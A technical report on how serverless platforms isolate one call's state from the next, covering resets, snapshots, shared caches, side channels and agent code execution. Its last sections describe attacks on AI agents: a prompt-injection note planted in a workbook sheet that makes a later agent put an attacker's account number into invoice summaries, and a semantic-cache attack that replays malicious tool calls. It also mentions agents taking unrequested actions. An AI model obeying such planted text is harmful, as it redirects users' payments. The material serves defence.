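Langfuse keeps customer projects in separate environments, but two calls from the same project can still share one, so state left by the first can reach the second. A platform can prevent this by building a new environment for every call or by returning the old one to a clean state before the next call arrives. Between 2020 and 2025, researchers worked on making the overhead of both methods low enough for calls that last only milliseconds.

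### What a new container costs

The simplest method is to start a new container for each call and delete it afterwards. In *Faasm*, Shillaker and Pietzuch (2020) timed this with Docker, a widely used container system, and a function that does nothing. Starting the container took 2.8 seconds, or 3.2 seconds with Python inside it. In *Groundhog*, Alzayat, Mace and colleagues (2022) estimated that the better general techniques take hundreds of milliseconds. They considered this too slow as well, because half of all function executions on Microsoft's Azure platform took less than 900 milliseconds and a quarter took less than 100.

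Keeping used environments ready avoids the startup wait but ties up memory. In *Aquifer*, Hu, Li and Yang (2026) analysed two weeks of Azure records, assuming that a platform keeps each environment for ten idle minutes. In 80% of cases, an environment would have served at most 16 calls before its ten idle minutes began. A fast clean start would therefore save memory as well as prevent leaks, and much of the research in this area aimed mainly to save memory.

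### Copying a clean process

Linux and similar systems can copy a running process with an operation called fork. A platform can use this to isolate calls by starting the function once, pausing it just before the first call and keeping the process as a template. It forks the template for each call and discards the copy after the copy has handled the call. Alice's payroll exists only in the copy that handled her call, and Bob's call gets its own copy. The Apache web server uses the same approach to isolate its clients' sessions.

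Forking is fast because the template and the copy share their memory at first. The kernel duplicates a page (a small, fixed-size block of memory) only when one of them writes to it. This happens while the call is running, so the user waits for it.

A more serious limit is that fork cannot capture a process with several threads, which are streams of work that run side by side in one program. The Node.js runtime for JavaScript has several, so Alzayat and colleagues could not test it with fork. According to *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), a complex tool with background threads crashes or deadlocks if a developer simply adds a fork to it. Fork does not work for microVMs either. Hu and colleagues explain that each microVM needs its own virtual processors, network devices and kernel records, which it cannot share with a template.

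The templates also take up memory. *Reducio* (Ramaswamy, Zhang and Ahmad, 2026) forked functions inside a virtual machine with encrypted memory and started them in about 10 milliseconds. But the templates for 21 Python functions occupied about 5 GiB, and a real platform might need tens of thousands of templates.

### Resetting a WebAssembly program

Shillaker and Pietzuch's research platform, Faasm, makes the reset easier by restricting how programs use memory. It runs functions as WebAssembly, an instruction format that compilers for many languages can produce. A WebAssembly program can normally use only one continuous block of memory, and its runtime stops any attempt to reach outside that block. Faasm can therefore run many isolated functions, called Faaslets, inside one ordinary process.

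A single block of memory is simple to save and restore. Faasm runs the function's initialisation code, saves the resulting memory and later maps the saved copy into a Faaslet. It maps the copy in again after each call, which discards whatever the call wrote. Creating a Faaslet from a saved copy took 0.5 milliseconds, or 0.9 with a Python interpreter, compared with about three seconds for the Docker containers.

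Shillaker and Pietzuch recommended the reset for functions that serve several tenants, and guaranteed that it clears private data from memory after every call. But Faasm also offers shared memory, which lets functions on the same machine work on the same data without copying it. Data in shared memory is meant to remain after a call ends. If the developer of the file-analysis tool put Alice's salaries there, resetting the private memory would not remove them.

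Faasm's speed depends on the program. Many Python benchmarks took no more than 25% longer than usual, while some took 50% to 60% longer and one that calculates digits of pi took 240% longer. In later tests by Alzayat and colleagues, most Python programs ran considerably slower on Faasm than on an ordinary platform, but C programs generally ran faster. Developers also have to be able to compile their code and all its libraries to WebAssembly.

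### Groundhog, step by step

Alzayat and colleagues wanted a reset that would work with existing functions, languages and Linux kernels. Their system, Groundhog, adds a manager program to each container. The manager sits between the platform and the process that runs the function, and it works as follows:

1. **Dummy call.** The manager starts the function and sends it a made-up request, which the developer supplies. This prompts the runtime to load code that languages such as Python often leave until it is first needed.
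2. **Snapshot.** The manager pauses the process and copies its memory and the state of all its threads. No customer's data has reached the process yet.
3. **Tracking.** Linux can keep a marker, called a soft-dirty bit, for each page of memory. The manager sets all the markers to 0, and the kernel changes a marker to 1 when a call modifies that page.
4. **Restore.** When the function returns its answer, the manager passes the answer on and pauses the process again. It uses the markers to find the modified pages and writes their old contents back. It also removes memory that the call added, restores memory that the call gave up, and resets the threads.
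5. **Release.** If another request has arrived in the meantime, the manager holds it until the restore is complete.

Alice therefore gets her total before the clean-up begins, and Bob's request cannot reach the process until the clean-up ends. The restore is fast because most calls change little memory. In the median test function, a call changed 3.3% of the process's memory pages.

Groundhog's manager has to undo changes to the memory layout piece by piece, by making the paused process issue system calls. *Rethinking Process Snapshots for Near-Warm Serverless Cold Starts* identifies this kind of reconstruction as a general obstacle to fast restores and proposes a kernel mechanism that would restore a process's records in bulk. Groundhog runs on an unmodified kernel, so it forgoes this possible speedup.

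Groundhog can skip the restore between callers who trust each other. A company could use this option to reset an environment only when the next call belongs to a different tenant. That would keep Alice's data from Bob with fewer restores, but it would not protect Alice from a library that a prompt injection had altered during one of her earlier calls.

### What the reset costs

Alzayat and colleagues tested Groundhog on OpenWhisk, an open-source serverless platform, with 58 functions: 28 in Python, 23 in C and seven in Node.js. The functions did jobs such as parsing web pages, compressing data and recognising text in images. For comparison, they ran the same functions on OpenWhisk with ordinary reuse and no cold starts, which is the fastest and least isolated arrangement.

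The median restore took 3.7 milliseconds, and a tenth of the functions needed 13 milliseconds or more. When the restore finished before the next call arrived, the only delay users saw came from tracking modified pages and passing requests through the manager. This increased total request time by a median of 1.5%, and by more than 7% for only one function in twenty.

Under constant load there are no gaps, so each restore delays the next call. Groundhog reduced throughput, the number of calls handled per second, by a median of 2.5% and by 49.6% at the 95th percentile. The wide range is mostly due to differences in how long the functions run. If a call takes *t* milliseconds and the restore takes *r*, a fully occupied environment can handle

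1,000 / (*t* + *r*) calls per second.

A 20-millisecond function with no restore handles 50 calls per second. With a 3.7-millisecond restore after each call, it handles 1,000 / 23.7, or about 42, if we ignore the overhead of tracking. That is a loss of 16%, so a company with ten fully occupied environments would need two more to make up for it. With the same restore time, a 900-millisecond function would lose only 0.4% of its throughput, while a 3-millisecond function would lose 55%.

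The measurements below follow the same pattern. They show the requests per second that four containers handled together under full load.

| Function | Time per call with ordinary reuse | Ordinary reuse | Groundhog | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| get-time (Python) | 2.9 ms | 1,039 | 552 | 257 |
| deltablue (Python) | 20 ms | 158 | 140 | 85 |
| json_loads (Python) | 102 ms | 36.5 | 35.3 | 30.7 |
| spectral (Python) | 593 ms | 6.45 | 6.40 | 6.24 |
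| get-time (Node.js) | 3.7 ms | 942 | 133 | Not possible |
| img-resize (Node.js) | 445 ms | 6.57 | 4.10 | Not possible |

The deltablue function closely resembles the worked example but lost only 11%. At 158 requests per second across four containers, each request already occupied a container for about 25 milliseconds, because the platform also does work between calls. The restore therefore made up a smaller share of the total time.

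Node.js performed much worse than its running times would suggest. It rearranges its memory aggressively, so the manager has more to undo. Its garbage collection also depends partly on time, and restoring the process to an earlier state disrupts that schedule. This slowed image resizing most, which took 54% longer even when calls were well spaced.

Restoring the environment after each call made one Python logging function five times faster. The function had a memory leak that slowed it down with every call, and each restore undid the leak. Ordinary reuse exposed nobody's data in this case, but it made later users wait an extra second.

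### What the reset covers

Groundhog would stop Alice's salaries from reaching Bob through the `rows` list. The list is in the process's memory, so the restore removes her entries even if the developer has not noticed the bug. The restore would also remove credentials that a call had stored in memory for one tenant.

The function might still give wrong answers. Groundhog takes its snapshot after the dummy call, so the list would start every call with the rows from the dummy spreadsheet. If that spreadsheet contained an invented invoice for a million euros, the function would tell every customer that it was their largest. The same fault would leak data if a developer used a real customer's file for the dummy call, because each restore would bring that customer's data back.

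An intruder who had taken over the runtime, as Avrahami did on Lambda, would lose control at the end of the call. The restore overwrites the intruder's code, and the code cannot fetch the next event before that happens because the manager controls delivery. If a compromised process never reports that it has finished, the manager sends it no more events. But the restore covers only one process and its threads, so a platform would have to find and stop any separate program the call had started.

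Groundhog does not restore files either. It currently avoids the problem by restricting how functions open files and network connections, so the file-analysis tool, which downloads spreadsheets to `/tmp`, would have to work differently. If a platform lifted the restriction without adding a way to reset the disk, Alice's spreadsheet would remain there as before. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a way to confine code written by agents, lists such a reset among its design goals. The system should capture a program's changes to files and keep or discard them when the program exits.

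The restriction on connections is awkward for the many functions that save time by opening a database connection once and reusing it for every call, as AWS advises. None of the 58 test functions needed such a connection. A function that does would have to reach the database through a service that the platform provides, so isolation could add more overhead than the measurements suggest. Isolation also limits caching. The login function that Jangda and colleagues described would lose any newly cached password at the end of each call, which removes the secret from its memory but also prevents later calls from reusing it.

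*TrEnv-X* (2025) cleans used containers so that other functions can run in them, closing all open connections in the process. It keeps the container's network settings, on the grounds that most functions never change them and that they contain no data from the last call. For functions that do change them, it has to build a new network environment.

Groundhog also depends on each container handling one call at a time. If Alice's and Bob's calls overlapped in one process, restoring it when Alice's call ended would destroy Bob's work, and waiting for Bob's call to finish would leave Alice's data in memory while his call ran.

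None of these resets affect data outside the container. Alzayat and colleagues assume that the platform and its customers control access to external storage correctly. If the tool's execution role can read every customer's uploads, a faulty or malicious call can read them even if its process starts clean.

### Copies that are too alike

Groundhog returns a process to its snapshot within a running container. A platform can also snapshot a whole microVM and create new environments from it. AWS announced a feature that does this, Lambda SnapStart, in November 2022. Brooker (2022) explained in *Lambda Snapstart, and snapshots as a tool for system builders* that AWS takes the snapshot, which includes memory, virtual device state and processor registers, after the function's initialisation code has run. Lambda can then clone the snapshot any number of times without repeating the initialisation.

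SnapStart shortens cold starts but does not give every call a new environment. It can also make environments identical when they should differ, even if they have never served the same call.

Suppose that the file-analysis tool saves each result under a name that the developer believes to be unique:

```python
env_id = uuid.uuid4()       # runs once, before the snapshot
count = 0

def handler(event, context):
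    global count
    count += 1
    name = f"{env_id}-{count}.json"
    save(name, analyse(event["file_id"]))    # shared storage
    return name
```

This works with ordinary cold starts, because each environment draws its own random identifier and the counter distinguishes its calls. Clones of a snapshot, however, all start with the same identifier and counter value. If Alice's and Bob's calls are the first in two different clones, their results are saved under the same name, so Bob's overwrites Alice's and she sees his invoices when she opens her file. Under Groundhog, the same code would fail within a single environment, because each restore would reset the counter.

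Random number generators have the same weakness. Many programs use a software generator that calculates a sequence of numbers from a random seed. Clones inherit the generator's state, so they produce the same sequence unless they are reseeded. Brooker, Graf and colleagues (2021), in *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots*, considered encryption the most critical case. Some common encryption methods need a different starting value for each message, and using one twice with the same key breaks their security. The US standard for one of these methods limits the chance of a repeat to one in 2³² (about one in four billion), but two clones that are not reseeded could repeat a value on their first message.

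Brooker and colleagues proposed two Linux mechanisms for this problem. The first lets a program mark memory that the kernel should erase before a snapshot. A random number generator can then detect that its state was erased and get a new seed. Programs can also use this to keep passwords and encryption keys out of the snapshot, which would otherwise copy them from memory to storage. The second mechanism is a number that increases whenever the system restores a clone. A platform can hold the first request until every program that monitors this number has responded to the change. Getting a new seed from the kernel took about 11 microseconds, so speed is not an obstacle.

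Neither mechanism helps with a value that the program generated before the snapshot and uses afterwards, such as `env_id`. Reseeding the generator doesn't change the identifier already stored in the variable, so the developer has to move the line that generates it into the handler. When SnapStart came out, Brooker reported that his team had worked with the OpenSSL, Linux and Java communities to make common generators reseed correctly. He also pointed out that clones cannot keep using copies of one network connection and have to reconnect, which takes up some of the time the snapshot saves.

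Clones may also be easier to attack. Operating systems place programs at unpredictable memory addresses so that an intruder cannot easily find the code or data to target. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) warns that clones can share one memory layout, so what an attacker learns from one may apply to the rest. The paper suggests replacing the snapshot from time to time or rearranging the memory during the restore.

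Restoring a snapshot for every call would raise the uniqueness problem each time, and would often be slower than expected. Firecracker can restore a microVM in as little as 4 milliseconds, according to Brooker, but most of the memory loads later, as the function accesses it. Alzayat and colleagues cite figures of 60 and 232 milliseconds for a one-millisecond function on two research systems that restore snapshots. *Readie* (2026) examined 6,833 sessions in which agents ran code and found that a snapshot from one run was often useless for later runs. Where a suitable snapshot existed, a fresh sandbox was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

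### A new sandbox for every request

*Unlocking True Elasticity for the Cloud-Native Era with Dandelion* (Kuchler, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that even a restored microVM is slow to start. Loading the snapshot, mostly the guest operating system, and reconnecting the microVM to its host took at least 8 milliseconds. Functions need that system to open files, make network connections and start threads as they would on any computer. The researchers' platform, Dandelion, doesn't let functions do these things, so it has no guest system to load.

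A developer divides a Dandelion program into two kinds of function. Compute functions contain the developer's code, which turns declared inputs into declared outputs and cannot make system calls. Communication functions send web requests, and only the platform can supply their code. To total the column in Alice's spreadsheet, the program would use a communication function to fetch the file and a compute function to add the numbers.

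Dandelion runs each compute function in a sandbox with its own region of memory. It copies the inputs into this region, where they appear to the function as files in folders, and releases the region once later steps have used the outputs. Alice's spreadsheet would never be on a disk that Bob's call could read, and a `rows` list would be empty at the start of every call. Developers would not have to clean up anything inside the sandbox.

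Kuchler and colleagues built four versions of the sandbox. On an experimental Arm computer, the fastest took 89 microseconds to start and run a trivial function. It relies on hardware that checks each memory access. The slowest used a small virtual machine without an operating system and took 889 microseconds, although using a standard Linux kernel reduced the time to 218 microseconds. Even the slowest version was more than ten times faster than the restored Firecracker microVMs.

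At these speeds, a platform no longer has to keep idle environments. Kuchler and colleagues replayed 20 minutes of real Azure traffic for 100 functions. Firecracker microVMs, with a common open-source system controlling how many stayed ready, held an average of 2,619 MB of memory. Dandelion held 109 MB, 4% as much, because it reserved memory only while requests were running. The slowest 1% of requests also took 46% less time, since none had to wait for a microVM to start.

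Creating a new sandbox for each request was sometimes faster than reusing one. In a test that multiplied matrices, Dandelion reached 4,800 requests per second, compared with 3,000 for Firecracker with 97% warm starts. Among larger applications, an image-compression program took 10.6% less time on average on Dandelion than on Firecracker, but a program that collected logs from several servers took 9.1% more.

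Dandelion's security depends on the communication functions, which run outside the sandboxes and handle requests from many programs. Kuchler and colleagues reduced the risk of relying on this trusted code by keeping it small and having it check each web request before sending it. They did not try to prevent side-channel attacks, in which one program infers another's secrets from effects such as timing.

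Dandelion's main drawback is that developers have to rewrite existing programs. It supports C, C++ and Python, but code that tries to open a network connection or start a thread gets an error. It is also poorly suited to programs that often have to synchronise large amounts of shared data, such as online games.

Some agent tools could move to Dandelion fairly easily. A master's student who had never used Dandelion took a few hours to adapt a program that turns a question into a database query. The program prepares a prompt, sends it to a language model, extracts the query from the reply, runs it on a remote database and formats the result. This takes about two seconds, mostly spent waiting for the model. A tool that gives an agent a command line or a web browser would be much harder to adapt, because it mostly starts programs and opens connections.

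## Caches and storage shared by many environments (2023 onward)

Dandelion creates a new sandbox for every request, but Bob could still receive Alice's data through systems outside the sandbox. A cache may answer Bob's call before any function runs. Many environments may use the same pool of database connections or load their libraries from the same disk, and different customers' environments run on the same processors.

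The evidence for leaks through these shared parts varies in strength. Some leaks are incidents, meaning they exposed real users' data. Others are demonstrations, in which researchers caused a leak on a working system, usually between their own accounts. The rest are theoretical, inferred only from how the system works.

### Cached answers to tool calls

A result cache stores a tool's answers so that a repeated call doesn't have to run the tool again. Suppose that the file-analysis company adds a tool called `total_latest_upload`, which totals the caller's most recent spreadsheet. The server identifies the caller from the access token that comes with the request, so the only argument is the currency. To save money, the developer puts a cache in front of the function, in a store that all the servers share:

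```python
def call_tool(name, args, caller):
    key = json.dumps([name, args], sort_keys=True)
    if key not in cache:
        cache[key] = run_function(name, args, caller)
    return cache[key]
```

Alice asks for her total in euros. The cache has no entry for this tool and currency, so the function runs and the cache stores her payroll total, 412,000. A minute later Bob asks for his own total in euros. His call has the same name and arguments as Alice's, so it produces the same cache key and returns her 412,000. The function never ran for Bob, so no reset or new sandbox could have prevented the leak.

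The older tool, `analyse_file`, takes a file number, so Alice's and Bob's calls would normally have different cache keys. But if Bob's agent sent Alice's file number, the cache would return her answer before the function could check whether Bob was allowed to access the file.

The corrected key includes the caller:

```python
    key = json.dumps([name, TOOL_VERSION, args,
                      caller.tenant_id, caller.user_id], sort_keys=True)
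```

The two identifiers have to come from the verified access token. If they came from the arguments, which the model fills in, a prompt injection could lead Bob's model to supply Alice's. The tenant's identifier alone would be enough only if everyone at Alice's company could see the same files, and her colleagues may not have access to the payroll. The version number prevents a new release of the tool from returning the old release's answers. Even with this key, the cache can return an outdated total after Alice uploads a corrected spreadsheet, so entries also need an expiry time.

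Published software uses both kinds of key. In source code on docs.rs, a documentation site, one MCP proxy builds the key for a tool call from the tool's name and arguments. Another version on the site is documented as using similar keys, and it can keep the cache in Redis, a data store that several copies of the proxy can share. Such keys are harmless if each proxy serves one user, and other settings may keep users apart, so the code shows how a leak could happen but isn't evidence that one did.

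FastMCP has published two descriptions of its cache. In one, the key consists of the method name and the arguments. In the other, the key also includes the requested tool version and the caller's access token, so that users with different permissions cannot share an entry. The TypeScript edition of FastMCP uses a hash of the token and puts all requests without a token in a single group, `anon`. If a gateway in front of the server checks each user's token and then removes it, Alice and Bob would both be anonymous to the cache, and it could again return her total to him.

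The MCP standard offers only limited help, through two caching hints that some server replies have carried since July 2026. One gives how many milliseconds a client may treat the reply as fresh. The other marks the reply as "public" or "private", and according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, a private reply belongs to one authorization context. By default, the software kits mark replies as private with a lifetime of zero. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* warns developers to use "public" only for results that are the same for every caller.

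However, the proposal by McCaffrey (2026) that introduced the hints covers lists of tools, prompts and resources, and the reading of resources, but not the results of tool calls. Developers who cache those results therefore have to design their own rules. Model Context Protocol (2026) also forbids clients from reusing a reply for a request with a different method or parameters, but Alice's and Bob's requests for a total in euros have the same method and parameters.

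### Caches that match similar questions

A semantic cache reuses a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. It turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treats two questions as a match if the similarity between their embeddings reaches a threshold. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* that an attacker can exploit this matching to control what another user's agent does.

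The attacker writes a malicious request and adds a string of characters that moves its embedding close to that of a question the victim is likely to ask. The system caches its response. When the victim asks that question, the cache returns the attacker's entry as a match, and the agent carries out the stored plan and tool calls without calling the model. The attacker doesn't need to break into the cache or overwrite an entry. Zhang and colleagues could also search for suitable strings using a publicly available embedding model instead of the one under attack.

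The attack demonstrates an integrity leak. Its hit rate was 86% for replacing a model's response and 90.6% for replacing an agent's tool calls. In one case study, a financial agent placed an order that its user had not intended.

Semantic caches can also make mistakes without an attacker. If a cache finds a match for a fraction *h* of questions, and the stored answer would be correct for a fraction *g*, then Zhang and colleagues proved that at least

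1 − *g*/*h*

of the matches are wrong. With a match for 60% of questions and a correct stored answer for 45%, at least a quarter of the matches return the wrong answer. A stricter threshold reduces *h*, and with it the savings that justified the cache. Giving each tenant a separate cache would stop one company's entries from reaching another, at the price of fewer matches.

### The ChatGPT leak of March 2023

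Even with a correct cache key, data can leak if the reply to one request goes to another. This happened at ChatGPT in March 2023 and exposed customers' data. OpenAI cached user information in Redis so that its servers did not have to query the main database for every request. The servers connected to Redis through redis-py, an open-source library that kept a pool of connections and reused each one for many requests.

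A connection worked like a pair of queues, with requests going in at one end and replies coming out at the other. If the server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the queues fell out of step:

1. Alice's request takes a connection from the pool and asks for her record.
2. The server cancels the request before reading the reply, and the connection goes back to the pool.
3. Bob's request takes the same connection and asks, correctly, for his record.
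4. The server reads the first reply in the queue, which is Alice's, and treats it as Bob's.

Usually the leftover reply was of the wrong type and caused an error, but if it was of the type the server expected, the server accepted it. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 March, OpenAI changed its server and accidentally caused a spike in cancelled requests, which made the fault much more likely.

Some users saw the titles of another user's conversations, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included names, email and payment addresses, card types and expiry dates, and the last four digits of card numbers, but not the full numbers. OpenAI believed far fewer people's details had reached someone else, because a subscriber had to open a misdirected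 confirmation email or visit the subscription page during that window to see them.

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, sent the library's maintainers a patch and added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. This check catches another user's data whatever bug caused the mix-up. For `total_latest_upload`, the developer could store the owner's identifier in each cached answer and compare it with the caller's before returning the answer.

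ChatGPT's servers were not serverless functions, but such functions often use connection pools too. Some developers put the pool in a separate service because thousands of environments, each with its own connections, could overwhelm a database. A new environment may then start with a connection that has already served other users. Resetting the environment, as Groundhog does, would not clear state left in that connection.

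### Shared volumes and package caches

A developer can also attach a network file system, or volume, to every environment of a function. Lambda supports this with Amazon's Elastic File System, which lets developers keep large libraries and machine-learning models outside the function's code. Unlike a file in `/tmp`, a file on a volume can affect calls in every environment and remains after the environments end.

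Suppose the file-analysis tool keeps a table of exchange rates and a Python library on a volume that its environments can write to. A prompt injection leads Alice's model to write a script that changes both files. The function reads the exchange rates during every call, so the next call in any environment uses the false rates.

The altered library spreads more slowly. Python normally loads a library once and keeps it in memory, so running environments keep using the clean version, while each new environment loads the altered one. Replacing an environment, which removed the intruder in Avrahami's attack on Lambda, therefore spreads the attacker's code here. If the function has ten environments that each live for two hours, with evenly spaced start times, one of them is replaced every 12 minutes, and after two hours all ten are running the attacker's code.

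A package cache can spread altered code in a similar way. Package managers keep copies of downloaded libraries so that later installations can skip the download. If many environments share a writable cache, a script in one could replace the copy of a popular library. Another environment that requests the same library and version would then install the altered copy. As with the faulty result cache, the key is incomplete, because the name and version do not prove that the contents are unchanged.

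The simplest defence is to give the environments read-only access to the shared files and have a separate deployment process make all updates. Developers can also record a hash of each library in advance and have the installer check the cached copy against it. This works only if tool calls cannot modify the recorded hashes. Files that a call needs to write should go in a separate directory for each tenant, with permissions that stop other tenants' calls from opening it.

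These leaks are theoretical. They follow from how file systems and package managers work, and the example is not a reported attack on an agent's tools.

### How Lambda shares container images

Lambda shares files between customers on a large scale, but in a way that prevents one customer from changing what another receives. *On-demand Container Loading in AWS Lambda* (Brooker, Danilov and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lambda loads container images, which package a function's code with everything the code needs. An image can be as large as 10 GiB, and Lambda can start 15,000 containers per second for a single customer. Copying a 10 GiB image to each container would require moving about 160 terabytes per second.

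Most of this copying is unnecessary because images have much in common. Lambda converts each image into a single file system and splits it into 512 KiB chunks. About 80% of newly uploaded functions contain no new chunks, mainly because automated systems upload the same image repeatedly. Among the rest, the median share of new chunks is 2.5%. Lambda therefore stores identical chunks once and caches them close to the machines that run functions.

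Encryption would normally prevent this, because two customers who encrypt the same chunk with different keys get different results. Lambda uses convergent encryption, in which the key comes from the data itself:

1. Lambda calculates a hash of the chunk, mixed with a value called a salt, and uses the result as the encryption key. Identical chunks with the same salt therefore have the same key.
2. It encrypts the chunk with that key. Identical chunks produce identical encrypted data.
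3. It names the encrypted chunk after a hash of its contents and uploads it only if no chunk with that name exists.
4. It lists the image's chunks in a manifest, with the key and a hash for each. It encrypts the list of chunk keys with another key that is unique to the customer.

A machine running a function for Alice's company can decrypt the company's manifest and get the keys to its chunks. Other machines may be able to fetch the same encrypted chunks from the cache, but they cannot read them without access to the manifest. Customers can therefore share stored data without sharing access to their manifests.

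The design also protects integrity. When a function changes a file from its image, Lambda writes the change to a separate encrypted area for that microVM and leaves the cached chunk unchanged. If a fault or an attack alters a chunk in the cache, the machine that downloads it detects the mismatch with the manifest and rejects the chunk. An altered library therefore could not spread through this cache as it could through a writable volume.

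A damaged chunk can still become unavailable, and a popular chunk may be part of many functions. Brooker and colleagues limit this risk by varying the salt over time and between data centres, which creates separate copies of the same chunk.

A known theoretical weakness of convergent encryption is that anyone who can guess a chunk's exact contents can work out its key. On Lambda, a customer might upload a guessed chunk and measure how quickly it loads. The median load time was 0.55 milliseconds from the shared cache and 36 milliseconds from the main store, so a fast first load could suggest that another customer had recently used the same chunk. But the attacker would have to guess all 512 KiB correctly and use the same salt, and would learn only that someone had the chunk. The images contain what developers put in them at deployment, so Alice's spreadsheet would not normally be there.

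### Finding a victim's machine

Functions from different cloud customers often share the hardware beneath the caches and volumes. Each customer's function runs in its own microVM or container, but programs on the same machine can affect one another's speed, which makes side-channel attacks possible.

The attacker first has to get a program onto the victim's machine, which is called co-location. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Everywhere All at Once*, studied how to do this on Google's Cloud Run. They needed a way to tell whether two instances were on the same machine, even though gVisor hides details such as how long the machine has been running. A program can still read a counter in the processor that starts at zero when the machine starts and rises at a steady rate. The start time is therefore

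current time − counter value / counter frequency.

If the counter reads 1.728 quadrillion and rises two billion times per second, the machine started 864,000 seconds (ten days) ago. Two instances with the same start time and processor model are very probably on the same machine, and the researchers confirmed this with a further test.

Cloud Run usually placed each account's instances on a preferred set of machines, so an attacker who simply launched many instances could miss the victim. In four of six combinations of data centre and victim account, none of the 4,800 instances launched this way shared a machine with the victim. But when a service was in high demand, Cloud Run spread its new instances over additional machines. The researchers created this demand by launching 800 instances of each of six services, six times, at ten-minute intervals.

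With this strategy, the researchers always shared a machine with at least one of the victim's instances. On average, they shared machines with 61% to 100% of the victim's instances, depending on the data centre and account, at a cost of $23 to $27 per data centre. In the largest data centre, they occupied 904 machines at once. The researchers used their own accounts as victims and took no data from them. Google received the findings in August 2023 and classified them as an abuse risk.

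In *Bit of a Close Talker*, Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) achieved co-location between different accounts on Microsoft's Azure Functions, also without trying to steal data. A customer can avoid co-location by renting a whole machine, but the cheapest ones cost $323 a month at AWS and $444 at Azure, more than ten times as much as running the same work on a serverless platform. The cloud provider can instead change how it chooses which machine runs each piece of work. *Kumo* (Shao, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations with 512 machines that changing this method alone could alter the likelihood of co-location by orders of magnitude.

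### Reading a neighbour's secrets

Cloud providers have doubted that an attacker could get much further, because other customers' programs create so much noise on a busy machine. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, tested this on Cloud Run. The processor's last-level cache is a small, fast memory that all its cores share. The attacking program fills part of this cache with its own data, waits, and measures how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means another program used that part of the cache in the meantime.

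The victim program created digital signatures with OpenSSL 1.0.1e, an outdated version of a common encryption library. For each signature, it processed a secret random number one bit at a time, and used the cache differently for a 0 than for a 1. The researchers detected the victim's activity in 47 of 52 attempts. In those 47, they recovered a median of 81% of the secret bits, with a 3% error rate among the recovered bits. The attack took 19 seconds on average once the two programs shared a machine.

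This demonstration shows that data can pass between customers on a public serverless platform. The method works only against a program whose use of the cache depends on a secret. An attacker could not use it to copy Alice's spreadsheet directly, but with enough bits from several signatures, they could calculate the program's private signing key.

Other attacks can read a victim's memory more directly. Cloudflare Workers, a serverless platform, runs thousands of customers' programs in a single process, so they start quickly but are less isolated from each other. Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, stole a login token from another program in the same process on the live platform. They used Spectre, a type of attack that exploits how processors guess which instructions come next and run them early.

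Their attack read up to 12 bits per second, compared with 120 bits per hour for an earlier one. Reading a 256-byte token would take about three minutes instead of 17 hours. The researchers, some of whom worked at Cloudflare, attacked only their own programs. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness, and has since improved its detection and added hardware protection for each customer's memory.

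In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues attacked ordinary virtual machines rather than serverless functions. On Google Cloud, they obtained the private encryption key of a web server in another virtual machine in an average of 15 hours. They ran both virtual machines on hardware reserved for the experiment, but Google and AWS confirmed that shared hosts use the same hardware and software. Google paid a bounty of more than $150,000, and both companies have since installed a fix.

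On AWS, the same attack revealed only harmless data from the host, because AWS keeps customers' memory out of reach of the software that manages the virtual machines. In *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, Saidi told AWS customers they did not need to do anything, but still advised them to separate workloads with instance, enclave or function boundaries. Alice and Bob share a function, so none of these boundaries separates them.

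## AI agents bring untrusted code and files that must last (2023–2026)

Avrahami had to exploit a flaw in a YAML library to run his own code on Lambda. Many agents have a tool built to run new code, so an attacker doesn't need such a flaw. Google's *Code execution*, for example, describes a tool that lets a model write Python, run it and revise it until it reaches an answer.

Agents also read leftover files that an ordinary program would ignore, so the text in them can become a prompt injection. But many tasks need files from earlier steps, so a platform cannot simply erase everything after each call.

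### Running code is the tool's normal job

Suppose that the file-analysis company adds a tool called `run_script`, so that its customers' agents can do calculations the developers did not foresee:

```python
WORK = "/tmp/work"

def handler(event, context):
    os.makedirs(WORK, exist_ok=True)
    result = subprocess.run(["python3", "-c", event["script"]],
                            cwd=WORK, capture_output=True, text=True)
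    return result.stdout + result.stderr
```

The handler starts a separate Python process for each script, so the script's variables disappear when it ends. Its files stay in `/tmp/work`, and a background program it started can resume during the next call. Each process also inherits the handler's environment variables, which on Lambda include the execution role's credentials.

An attacker could sign up as a customer and send a malicious script directly, or plant text in a file to get someone else's model to write such a script. In both cases the function works as its developers intended, so they have no flaw to fix.

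Harmless scripts cause trouble too, because nobody knows in advance which files they will create. Alice's and Bob's models may both choose the name `output.csv`, and if Bob's script then fails to write its file, it may return Alice's. Agents also take actions that nobody requested, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites measured rates of up to 17.1% for harmless ones. Even tidying a folder can do harm if the folder also holds another customer's work.

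### A leftover file can become an instruction

An ordinary function reads a leftover file only if its code opens that file, but an agent may begin by listing the folder and opening anything that looks relevant. What it finds goes into the model's context, the text the model works from. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains that a model cannot reliably tell retrieved data from commands it should obey.

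An untrusted spreadsheet that Alice's agent handles could therefore mislead Bob's agent:

1. Alice asks her agent to compare the prices in a supplier's workbook. An attacker has added a sheet called "README" to it.
2. Her model writes a script that exports every sheet as a text file. The file `/tmp/work/README.txt` now contains the attacker's note: the supplier's bank details have changed, and every invoice summary should give the new account number.
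3. Alice receives a correct price comparison. The note stays in the environment.
4. Bob asks his agent to summarise the invoices due this week. His call reaches the same environment, and his model lists the folder, finds the note beside his invoices and opens it.
5. The model takes the note for part of Bob's material and puts the attacker's account number in the summary. Bob's company pays the attacker.

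Nobody tricked Alice's model, since exporting every sheet is a reasonable way to read a workbook. Bob could have reviewed his agent's script before it ran, but a script that lists a folder and prints its text files looks harmless.

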